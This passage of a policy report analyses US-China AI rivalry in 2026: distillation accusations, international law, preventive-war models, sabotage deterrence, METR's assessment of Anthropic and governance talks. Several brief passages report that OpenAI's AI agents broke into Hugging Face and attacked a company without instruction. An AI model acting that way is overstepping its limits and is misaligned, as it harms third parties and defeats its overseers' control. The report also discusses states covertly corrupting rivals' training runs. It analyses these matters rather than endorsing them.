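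On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency formally accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of running distillation campaigns. The agencies claimed that distillation was "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy, CyberScoop reported. They said the campaigns had begun by late 2024 and thought the Chinese government probably knew about them, according to the Associated Press (2026).

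China's commerce ministry replied the next day, in a statement translated in National Law Review's *China's Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of "Industrial-Scale" AI Distillation*. The ministry called distillation a neutral technique that AI companies everywhere use, and accused Washington of using its security agencies to protect private businesses and a monopoly on computing power. It also objected to the geographical restrictions in American companies' user agreements. It threatened countermeasures if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies, but offered to discuss the matter in the AI talks that the two presidents had agreed to hold.

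CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026) reports that the ministry also said American companies distil Chinese models, a charge it had already made in July. The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because DeepSeek's licence for its 2025 reasoning model expressly allowed distillation, while OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their outputs to train competing models. The ministry did not address the fake accounts, which are the strongest part of the American case. But American developers trained their own models on text and images collected from the internet, often without permission, which makes their complaint less persuasive.

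People also disagree about how much distillation has helped China. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese companies thought it was only one factor, along with better engineering, algorithms and data. A delay at Z.AI is some evidence that distillation matters. The company's next flagship model missed its planned November release partly because American safeguards against distillation had improved, according to an unnamed source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). But that month Z.AI released a smaller model and said that a new design let it match much larger ones, which suggests that the company also has its own ideas.

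American policy became tougher in 2026, though it has relied more on warnings than penalties. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* records that in April a House committee voted 43–0 for a bill to identify and punish foreign companies that extract capabilities from American models. A day later, the White House promised in a memorandum to share information with developers and consider ways to hold those responsible accountable. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* adds that the State Department then reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments and sent Beijing a formal message. In August, four senators from both parties introduced the *BLADE Act* (2026), which has a similar aim to the House bill.

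American and Chinese officials also met in Chengdu in July, where the Americans warned that some distillation might be intellectual-property theft. According to Reuters, the Chinese side said it was open to acting against theft but made no firm commitment. A new American limit on Chinese companies' access to advanced chips abroad took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. China threatened countermeasures, but both leaders promised closer cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

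### Missing rules or ordinary rivalry?

The rules on distillation are unclear. It is not illegal in itself, but a company that breaks an American developer's terms of service has broken a contract. Courts have not settled whether a model's answers can be trade secrets. The Center for Data Innovation (2026), a think tank, doubts that existing American laws on hacking and trade secrets can stop large campaigns with state connections. It supports the House bill but thinks it defines the offence too broadly, because the definition depends heavily on terms that companies write themselves. Chinese developers have asked their own regulator where ordinary use of a foreign model ends and organised collection begins, according to Reuters.

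Governments could settle part of the dispute by agreeing to allow distillation in general but forbid the use of fraudulent accounts, and to investigate complaints. Companies would then know the limits, and a government could treat a violation as fraud rather than as a hostile act by another state.

A similar rule has a discouraging record, however. In September 2015, Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal commercial secrets. Chinese hacking of American companies seems to have fallen for a while, but by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement. Laws against stealing trade secrets have not prevented allegations of AI theft either. In 2024, the US Justice Department charged a former Google engineer with stealing AI secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies.

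Rivalry better explains how serious the dispute became. American officials care about distillation mainly because they fear that it will strengthen China's armed forces and weaken US chip controls. Those controls give Chinese companies more reason to distil. If a Canadian company had used thousands of fake accounts, Anthropic would probably have sued it, and three security agencies would not have issued a warning. The lack of rules gave the United States and China something to argue about and no accepted way to settle it, but they would probably have found other grounds for a technology dispute.

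### What international law already offers

States already have a general duty not to let others use their territory to cause serious harm abroad. In October 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than forty sailors died. In 1949, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible because its government must have known about the mines and had given no warning, though the court did not find that Albania had laid them. Albania paid compensation only in the 1990s.

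The duty can also cover damage by private companies. In the 1920s and 1930s, fumes from a smelter in Trail, British Columbia, damaged crops and forests across the border in Washington State. Canada agreed to arbitration and paid for the damage. In 1941, the arbitrators ruled that no state may allow fumes from its territory to cause serious injury in another, provided there is "clear and convincing" evidence.

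Applied to AI, this duty would require a government to take reasonable steps against a danger that it knew or should have known about, but not to prevent every accident. Governments disagree about whether the duty binds them in cyberspace. France, Germany and the Netherlands think it does, while the United States and Britain have not accepted this. If it does apply, a government that requires developers to report dangerous incidents will find it harder to claim ignorance after an accident. A less responsible government might therefore choose not to require these reports.

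It is usually much harder to hold a state responsible for a company's conduct as if it were the state's own. Under articles that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001, a company's actions count as the state's only if the company was exercising governmental authority or acting on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, or if the state later adopts the conduct as its own. Even when the International Court of Justice found in 1986 that the United States had armed, trained and paid rebels in Nicaragua, it did not hold the country responsible for all their abuses. States accepted a much broader rule for space, where each government is responsible for the activities of its private companies, but they have no equivalent for AI.

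By this standard, the Hugging Face break-in was OpenAI's act, not the United States'. The American accusation over distillation does not meet the standard either, because a government can know what a company is doing without having ordered it. Knowledge could support a claim that China neglected its duty to prevent harm, but the United States would first have to show that distillation violated one of its rights, which China denies.

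Proof is another obstacle, since most of the evidence is in the developer's or the government's records. In the Albanian case, the judges allowed Britain to rely more on inference because it could not investigate on Albanian territory. But the International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states consent, and neither the United States nor China accepts its jurisdiction in general.

International law also generally lets a government refuse to sell chips, expel diplomats or ban an app without proving that the other side did wrong, unless a treaty says otherwise. These measures are quick and legal, so an injured government will usually prefer them to a lawsuit. But they don't establish who was right, and the other government can respond in the same way.

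### Is the lack of a crisis reassuring?

None of these incidents led a government to threaten force. That fits the longer record of cyber attacks, which have caused heavy damage but little military escalation. Governments could respond without going to war, and in the most heated disputes they also had reasons to stay on good terms. France depends on American technology and protection, and China wanted to preserve its trade truce with the United States.

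Past incidents involved weaker models and caused no known deaths. The 2025 espionage campaign needed people to choose the targets and make some decisions, whereas the Hugging Face agents attacked a company without anyone telling them to. More capable models could also help defenders, as Anthropic intended when it gave infrastructure operators early access to Mythos. But fixes take time, and a poor hospital or a small country may install them long after attackers have obtained a comparable model.

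As with nuclear war, the absence of disasters so far does not show that the risk is small. If there had been 100 serious AI incidents, each with an independent 3 percent chance of causing a military crisis, the chance of avoiding any crisis would have been about 5 percent (0.97<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.05). There have been far fewer than 100 well-documented cases, too few to tell whether the risk per incident is closer to 3 percent or 0.1 percent. If incidents rose to 300 a year, a 3 percent risk would mean an average of nine crises a year, while a 0.1 percent risk would mean about one every three years.

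These calculations treat all incidents as equally dangerous, which is probably their biggest error. If OpenAI's agents had shut down hospitals in France and killed patients, the French government would have known which company was responsible and that the United States, its ally, had chosen not to require federal safety tests. France would still have been very unlikely to use force against the United States. China might respond differently to the same accident, especially if it suspected that OpenAI's explanation was a cover for an American attack.

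## Could fear of a rival's AI progress lead a state to attack?

A government may attack a rival because it expects AI to make that rival much stronger. This can happen without an accident, and even if the rival has harmed nobody and has no plans to do so. Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, writes in the volume by Kreps and colleagues that leaders rarely start wars by accident, so an AI race would cause a war only if it gave them a motive to use force and deterrence then failed.

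### What outsiders can see

The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the security dilemma is worst when attack is easier than defence and when outsiders cannot tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. AI meets the second condition, since software that plans a company's deliveries can also coordinate a swarm of drones. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, because its civilian and military uses look alike and both are spread throughout the economy. An inspector who looked closely enough to tell them apart would also learn the other side's trade secrets and military weaknesses.

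Outsiders can see large data centres and estimate how much computing power a country has. But a developer may rent computers in another country, and Miles Brundage doubts that external signs alone will show whether a data centre is doing civilian or military work.

It is less clear that AI makes attack easier. James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, guesses that it will favour defenders in land wars, because attackers have to cross open ground under better-aimed fire. He adds that armies worried about hidden intrusions in their computers may hesitate to start complicated operations. Neither guess is likely to give much reassurance to a government that assumes the worst.

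METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) illustrates how little outsiders know about a leading developer. Over about eleven weeks, Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power, staff surveys and about 15 interviews. METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. Even with this access, METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. At those rates, two years of work would bring as much progress as 2.6 or 6 years at the old pace.

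METR wrote about 100 pages, but Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, who accepted that this made METR's work harder to check but feared showing other developers how to go faster. His fear is reasonable, and it shows why openness is difficult, because the details that would help a rival judge Anthropic's lead would also help it catch up.

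METR found that Anthropic's earlier public risk report, published in August, understated the acceleration in AI progress. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at released models could still argue that progress had been steady apart from a jump with Mythos. The acceleration became clear only when METR included unreleased models.

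Governments can also use spies to learn about a rival's AI progress. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* predicts that China will follow American AI development closely and says American security is probably not good enough to prevent this. But stolen files don't reliably show what a developer will achieve next. METR changed its view several times about what might hold Anthropic back, even though the researchers it worked with were trying to help it understand.

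### When would an attack pay?

In a 1995 article, *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon asked why states fight when a war leaves both with less to share. Suppose two states dispute something worth 1. The state that fears its rival's progress would win a war today with probability *p* but suffer losses worth *a*, so it can expect *p* − *a* from fighting. The rival would suffer losses worth *b*, so it can expect 1 − *p* − *b*. Any division that gives the worried state between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b* is better for both than war.

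One of Fearon's explanations for war is that a state cannot bind itself to keep a promise once it has become stronger. Suppose the rival's progress will reduce the worried state's chance of winning to p′, and the two sides strike a bargain only after this shift. The most the worried state can then get is p′ + b, because the rival would rather fight than give up more. Attacking now is better if p − a is greater than p′ + b, which is the same as

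p − p′ > a + b.

A preventive attack therefore pays if the shift in power exceeds the two sides' combined costs of war.

If p is 0.6, p′ is 0.2 and each side's cost is 0.1, attacking now is worth 0.5 to the worried state, while waiting brings at most 0.3. The shift of 0.4 exceeds the combined costs of 0.2, so the state attacks. The rival can expect only 0.3 from this war, so it would rather promise the worried state 0.55 and keep 0.45. But the worried state knows that the rival could break that promise once it was stronger. War follows even though both sides would prefer the deal and neither is mistaken about the other.

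Doubt about the rival's progress can prevent the attack. If the advance is only 40 percent likely, the expected shift falls to 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, which is less than the combined costs. With these numbers, the worried state would attack only if it thought the advance more likely than not.

Nuclear weapons raise the costs far above either figure. Suppose retaliation would cost the attacker ten times the value of what is in dispute, and an attack has a 5 percent chance of provoking it. This adds 0.5 to the attacker's expected costs and brings the combined costs to 0.7. If the chance is 10 percent, retaliation alone adds 1, and no shift in power can justify attacking, since p − p′ cannot exceed 1. In the 1960s, American officials considered bombing China's nuclear sites but decided to accept a Chinese bomb, even though China could not yet retaliate with nuclear weapons.

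This result depends on what leaders think is at stake. They might accept a 5 percent risk to their cities if they believed a rival's AI would end their country's independence, because losing independence might seem almost as bad as losing the cities. If retaliation would be only one and a half times as bad as losing what is at stake, the same 5 percent risk adds just 0.075, which brings the combined costs to 0.275. A shift of 0.4 that is sure to happen then makes attack worthwhile again.

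### Deterrence by sabotage

A state could also try to stop a rival's AI project without going to war. This possibility is central to *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (founder of the data company Scale AI). Superintelligence means AI that far surpasses people at almost all intellectual work. Wildeford summarises their argument in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, writing that the first state to build superintelligence could probably dominate the world. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang therefore expect other states to sabotage any project that comes close. Those states might first secretly corrupt training runs, then damage data centres if that failed.

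Each major power could do this to the others, so none would dare to race for a monopoly. Hendrycks and his co-authors call the situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They say this form of deterrence may soon exist and that states should manage it carefully, and they deny calling for attacks.

Sabotage can be worthwhile even when war is not. Suppose a secret operation has an even chance of preventing the shift of 0.4, which makes it worth 0.2 to the attacker. The attacker loses 0.02 by carrying it out and faces a 1 percent chance of nuclear retaliation, which would again mean a loss of ten times the stake. The expected loss is 0.12, so sabotage looks worthwhile. If the chance of retaliation is 2 percent, the expected loss rises to 0.22 and sabotage is no longer worthwhile. The decision can therefore depend on a single percentage point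 of risk, and no intelligence service can estimate the risk that precisely.

For similar reasons, Mueller thinks small attacks are harder to deter than large ones. An attacker that expects to stay hidden has little reason to fear punishment. A state that is losing the race also may not fear retaliation in kind, because it might welcome an exchange that damaged both sides' AI projects but hurt the leader more.

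Critics give different reasons why the scheme would fail. Michael Mazarr of RAND argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the threat is not credible, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He also doubts that intelligence about AI progress would ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war, and sees no obvious point at which a state should attack. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that poor intelligence could lead a government to miss a decisive advance, or to mistake ordinary work for one and attack needlessly.

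Better computer security would also make deterrence more difficult. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a paper that supports deterrence in some circumstances, expects deterrence to slow AI progress rather than stop it. If developers learned to keep saboteurs out, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which the paper considers dangerously unstable. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to frontier AI development, points out in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) that laboratories would need security strong enough to stop terrorists from stealing their models but weak enough for foreign governments to watch and sabotage them. It rates the risk of war in such a world as high.

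Mazarr's objection is much weaker against a single covert operation than against the threat of a large attack. Stuxnet, the closest precedent, did not start a war, but Iran kept enriching uranium. AI sabotage may therefore be too weak to stop a determined country but common enough to cause crises. A saboteur might not need to reach the rival's territory. As *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes, a large share of the world's advanced chips comes from Taiwan, which China claims.

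### Would faster and more visible progress help?

Sarah Kreps prefers fast and visible progress to a long period of uncertainty before artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can reason, learn and plan across many fields. She compares that period to the superpower crises of 1945 to 1962. Outsiders could follow progress through signs such as the energy use of data centres, so developers could still keep their code and data secret.

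Kreps also hopes that governments and companies will use AGI to simulate crises. Each would build its own system but test it on shared assumptions. Leaders on both sides might then have similar expectations about how each side would react to sanctions or a blockade. Kreps admits that the systems could make errors and that leaders might trust them too much.

Openness does not remove the motive for a preventive attack, because Fearon's condition can hold even when both sides are perfectly informed. Suppose the worried state in the earlier example holds back because it thinks its rival has a 40 percent chance of making the advance. If better information shows that the chance is 80 percent, the expected shift rises to 0.32 and attacking becomes worthwhile. Better information can also prevent an attack. A government that feared a 60 percent chance would attack, since the expected shift of 0.24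 exceeds the costs of 0.2, but it would wait if it learned that the true figure was 20 percent. Openness therefore reduces the danger if governments usually overestimate their rivals, as Kreps expects them to do when they are uncertain. At Anthropic in 2026, though, the private evidence was more alarming than the evidence the company had published.

Speed has a similar drawback. It shortens the period of uncertainty but can make the shift in power larger and leave less time to negotiate. Brundage points out that the superpowers had years to develop ideas about deterrence and set up regular talks, whereas AI could change the strategic situation within weeks or months. Kreps assumed in 2025 that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. Anthropic's progress has since accelerated, but mostly out of public view. Fast, hidden progress gives governments less time to react and doesn't reduce the uncertainty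 that worries Kreps.

### Would nuclear weapons still deter?

Fearon's chapter in the RAND volume is more reassuring than the 1995 article might suggest. A country with advanced AI could escape nuclear retaliation only by destroying almost all of its enemy's weapons at once or stopping almost all that the enemy launched. Fearon thinks both are unlikely.

An attacker attempting a disarming strike would have to find submarines, mobile launchers and hidden bombers at the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse them under real conditions. Even a superintelligent planner could not reliably estimate the odds of success. The defender could meanwhile build decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks and choose where to send its forces by a random draw that no computer could predict.

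Near-perfect missile defences would not end the threat either, because bombs can also arrive in smuggled cargo or on underwater drones. Russia seems to have developed Poseidon, a long-range nuclear-powered torpedo, partly because it was concerned about American missile defences.

Fearon uses North Korea to show how much protection a small arsenal gives. The country has about 7 percent of the US population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make an invasion extremely dangerous. If nuclear weapons keep making invasion this dangerous, even explosive economic growth from AI would not enable the United States or China to conquer the other. Fearon compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk. The side that cares more about the outcome can outbid a stronger opponent.

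This weakens the case for a preventive attack. A nuclear state that falls behind in AI has less to fear from the future because its arsenal will still protect it. Attacking now is also more dangerous because the leader can retaliate with its own arsenal. In the condition, p′ falls less for vital interests and the costs stay high.

The argument is less reassuring for countries without nuclear weapons. Fearon also accepts that AI could help a country seize territory that a nuclear power considers less than vital. For example, better targeting might let China disable American forces near Taiwan at the start of an invasion. Advances that made a first strike somewhat more effective could lead to costly arms racing, and in a crisis each side might fear that the other was about to strike. States can respond by making their forces harder to find, but new submarines, for example, take years to build,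 while AI models improve in months. Fearon replies that weapons designed by AI also need factories, training and reorganised armies, so the attacker would face delays too.

### What leaders believe

Even if Fearon is right about AI's abilities, he may fail to predict how governments will act. Mueller argues that stability depends on leaders' beliefs about AI, which may differ greatly from the facts. A leader who thinks a rival will soon be able to destroy their country's nuclear forces may attack even if no such ability is possible. Mueller mentions Japan in 1941 as a state that went to war out of desperation, with disastrous results.

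*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumptions used to justify an American race to superintelligence also make that race extremely dangerous. People who want the United States to race often assume that superintelligence would provide a decisive military advantage. A rival that shared this assumption would see an American lead as a threat to its survival and would have a strong reason to attack first.

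Disbelief in superintelligence may currently be reducing the danger. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests that many policymakers will dismiss superintelligence as science fiction because they have no experience of it, and finds it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. IAPS reports that influential people in China seem more likely than those in the United States to doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence. Mueller adds that Beijing might prefer to let the Americans do the pioneering work and then copy it. Sabotage would then damage research that China hoped to use.

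Researchers who have studied preventive war in detail also tend to think that AI is unlikely to cause one. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash set out the variables that affect the risk and apply them to AGI. Burdette, Mueller and two colleagues later wrote an article on six ways AI could cause the next big war "and why it probably won't". No state has gone to war over a rival's AI progress, so these judgements rest on theory and on analogies with other technologies.

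Disbelief is an unreliable safeguard, because a government could change its mind quickly after a striking demonstration or an alarming intelligence report. Mueller advises the leading country not to exaggerate the military power that AGI would bring. But AI companies have strong reasons to promise dramatic results because they need investors, and they influence public expectations much more than the US government does.

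### What rules could change

Most current AI laws barely affect the conditions that could lead to a preventive war. An incident report required by California law may help prevent an accident, but it does little to change what the Chinese government expects from the next American model. To make an attack less attractive, AI governance would have to give states better information, reduce the expected shift in power, or make states' promises more credible.

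| Measure | What it would change | Does it need a treaty? |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators publish findings about developers | Information | No |
| Each government checks the other's developers | Information | Yes, or a similar agreement |
| States protect their nuclear forces and AI infrastructure | Expected shift | No |
| Rivals jointly limit the pace of frontier AI | Expected shift | Yes, with verification |
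| The leader shares technology or benefits in advance | Expected shift and need for promises | No |
| The leader promises not to exploit its advantage | Credibility of promises | Yes, but a treaty may not be enough |

Anthropic has shown that a company can provide better information without a treaty. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, in October Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, equipment and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. They can publish their findings without prior approval, although Anthropic can still remove some information, including certain details of how its models are built. The arrangement can reassure Chinese officials only if they trust METR, an American non-profit, and it gives US officials no information about Chinese developers. Mutual checks would require an agreement, and each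 side would worry about exposing its secrets.

A state can unilaterally reduce the expected shift by preparing for a rival's success. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, whether or not it wins the race. If such preparations kept p′ at 0.45 instead of 0.2 in the earlier example, the shift would be only 0.15 and an attack would not be worthwhile. Mueller notes that many such measures threaten no one, though they can be expensive.

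A slowdown is harder to arrange. If the leading country slows down alone, power shifts less in its favour, but its rival may overtake it and shift power the other way. A joint limit avoids this problem only if each side can tell whether the other is keeping to it.

Promises are the most difficult part because the balance of power would shift after they were made. The leading state could sign a treaty that forbids it to exploit its advantage, then withdraw once it no longer feared the consequences. Its promise is credible only if breaking it would still harm that state after the shift. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose that each side leave its AI projects open to sabotage. Mueller points out that a country cannot both protect its AI infrastructure as well as possible and leave it vulnerable to reassure a rival. In the United States, private companies own most of that infrastructure and might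 refuse to expose it.

The leader could instead give something away before the shift. In the first example, the worried state expects 0.5 from attacking and at most 0.3 from waiting, so immediately receiving something worth more than 0.2 would remove its reason to attack. The leader could offer this and still gain, because avoiding the war raises its own payoff from 0.3 to 0.7. It might offer access to its best models, advanced chips or a concession in another dispute. It could do this through a sale or a grant, without a treaty. Sharing technology would also reduce the shift itself, but it could give the recipient better tools for an attack. For longer arrangements, Mueller favours benefits that continue only as long as both sides behave well.

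A treaty could also define which AI projects are unacceptable, giving deterrence by sabotage the threshold that Mazarr finds it lacks. Brundage sees an important difference between threatening force against a state that has broken an agreed standard and attacking because no standard exists. Governments that knew the limit could avoid crossing it by mistake, although a finding that a state had crossed it could help to justify an attack, as in the case of Iran.

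## Are governments closing the gaps, and do their methods reduce tension?

High-level talks between governments since 2023 have produced declarations, a scientific panel and a plan for a hotline, but no international agreement limits how quickly or how far a country may develop frontier AI. Meanwhile, the United States has used binding export controls to keep advanced chips from China, and China has responded with controls of its own.

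### Summits and the United Nations

At the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Britain and the United States set up institutes to test models, and other countries followed. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks.

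This consensus broke down at the Paris summit in February 2025. About sixty countries, including China, signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but the United States and Britain refused. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that too much regulation could kill the industry. The British government had nearly the opposite complaint, that the statement was vague about global governance and didn't address national security enough. Chesterman writes that many attendees thought the summit was more like a trade show. The organisers had already replaced "safety" with "action" in its name, and Britain and the United States also renamed their safety institutes.

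The institutes still work together. Rebecca Finlay, who runs the non-profit Partnership on AI, considers their international network one of the summits' most tangible results (*AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, 2026). The network cannot give orders to developers, but its work may be useful later because governments would need common ways to measure what a model can do before they could agree on limits.

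On 1 July 2026, a 40-member United Nations scientific panel on AI released its preliminary report. The panel warned that governments need evidence to act but that it may be too late once the evidence is clear, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). A week later, governments met in Geneva for the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) describes calls for cooperation, human rights and wider access to the technology, but no binding commitments.

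The Dialogue's organisers had received more than 1,500 written submissions. Most groups ranked safety first, but governments prioritised building their own capacity to use and manage AI, according to EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). Most UN members have no frontier developers, and many apparently worry more about missing out on AI than about a lack of rules for it. After the Dialogue, the UN launched a commission of political leaders and technology executives to expand access to AI rather than regulate it. According to Stokel-Walker's *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (2026), Annalena Baerbock, the president of the General Assembly, admitted that agreement among 193 states was "almost impossible".

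### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have made more specific promises to each other. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. In May 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists. In September, Trump and Xi agreed to create a channel to communicate about AI incidents (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026)) and to hold a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits.

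Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed AI should not launch major military operations without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the more general Chinese account, Xi said the two countries should make sure that AI always remains under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. Bessent's wording doesn't specify what counts as "major" or how much a person must do. For example, an officer with ten seconds to approve a computer's list of targets would be involved but would have little control. Neither government has a way to check what the other's officers do.

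The incident channel could be more useful. If AI agents from an American company broke into Chinese infrastructure, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Washington would need a way to tell Beijing that it had not ordered an attack. But Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asks how the agreement defines an incident and who will be at each end of the line. A hotline also works only if someone answers, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

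Optimists expect these small steps to lead to larger ones. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an essay republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), identifies four dangers that worry governments with very different political systems: cyber attacks on critical systems, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and AI that escapes human control. Several governments have also chosen similar tools, such as tests before release and quick reports of serious incidents. South Korea and China both use a training threshold of roughly 10<sup>26</sup> operations to identify the most powerful models. The essay points out that international rules for aviation and nuclear safety also began with narrow, practical measures.

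These similarities would make a common standard easier to write. However, most of the examples are separate national rules or company frameworks, so they show that governments have similar fears but not that they are willing to accept joint limits. The hotline doesn't show that willingness either, because it costs very little and takes nothing away from either country's AI programme, so even a slightly worried government would agree to it. The Straits Times also quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, who considers an AI arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

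### Autonomous weapons

Governments agreed in Geneva on 21 November 2026 to begin working on rules for weapons that can choose and attack targets with little or no human oversight, after 13 years of talks. About 100 countries wanted a binding agreement, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed one, according to Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). Some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", so the conference chose "develop" (Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*). Diplomats have until 2028 to produce a text, and the decision leaves open whether that text will be binding.

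The UN talks on AI weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 members decide by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that advocacy groups mainly blamed Russia for the delay. But the United States also wants more freedom to develop these weapons.

This outcome fits the narrower version of the behavioural claim, that states agree on rules when the powerful ones expect to lose without them. The countries that resisted rules were those with the most to gain from autonomous weapons. Governments have also been inconsistent about the danger. Chesterman notes that many quietly tolerated Ukraine's use of such weapons because they sympathised with its defence against Russia.

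### What states have done alone

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022 and has changed the rules many times since. In January 2025, the Biden administration sorted countries into three groups with different access to chips. The Trump administration scrapped that plan in May and later began to review some sales to China case by case. The most advanced Nvidia chip that Chinese companies can now buy with a licence is the H200, which Bessent calls second-tier.

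Chinese companies could still rent better chips in other countries. On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump met Xi, the Commerce Department tried to stop this. The new rule requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. The American government has also ordered its civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems, as Global Times' *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026) reports.

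China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies in October 2026. According to an AsiaOne report from that month, the draft would restrict the deployment of certain models abroad but would let foreigners keep using Chinese AI through websites and apps. The draft would exempt technology that is already public. The commerce ministry said one purpose was to prevent misuse.

Both governments are also working more closely with their own AI developers. In July 2025, the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, and since June 2026 American companies have been able to give the government early access to new models. An opinion piece in UN Today, a magazine for UN staff, uses the term "soft nationalization" for the greater control that governments are considering. The writer is concerned that Anthropic alone decided who could use Claude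 Mythos, with no public body to hold it accountable.

More state control could fill this gap at home but make foreign governments more suspicious. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, it was plausible that the company had lost control of a test. If it worked closely with the US military, a victim in China would have more reason to suspect that Washington had ordered the break-in. Under international law, the United States is also more likely to be responsible for a company's actions if it directs them.

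### Avoiding an ungoverned space or competing to own it?

Most of the binding international measures on AI so far restrain other countries' developers. If governments mainly feared unregulated AI development, they would probably restrain their own developers and ask others to do the same. American chip controls limit what Chinese companies can build, but not what American companies can build with the same chips. Bessent argued for winning the race, saying that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

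Safety and rivalry are hard to separate, though. A government that sincerely fears the misuse of AI may think the technology is safest in its own hands, and keeping chips away from a careless developer could prevent an accident. The American agreement to give up autonomous decisions in major military operations would restrain both sides if it holds. But in the same week, the United States opposed binding rules on autonomous weapons. Its conduct looks more like President Truman's claim to the American continental shelf than the sharing of Antarctica among states.

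The comparison with territory is limited, because nobody can own AI as a state owns its seabed. Knowledge spreads, and American control of the best chips has not stopped Chinese companies from building strong models. In March 2026, the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7 percent on Chatbot Arena, which was more than the 1.7 percent of a year earlier but still a small lead. Competing for control of AI may therefore bring the hostility that comes with a territorial claim without ever settling who controls it.

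### Why joint rules are scarce

In March 2026, Chatham House published *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a research paper by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues. They blame the deadlock on governments' incentives rather than a failure to foresee the danger. The United States hosts many of the largest AI companies and can regulate them by itself, so it has no reason to accept foreign limits. China will not let outsiders examine confidential models and training methods. Other countries fear losing access to the technology if they press for strict rules.

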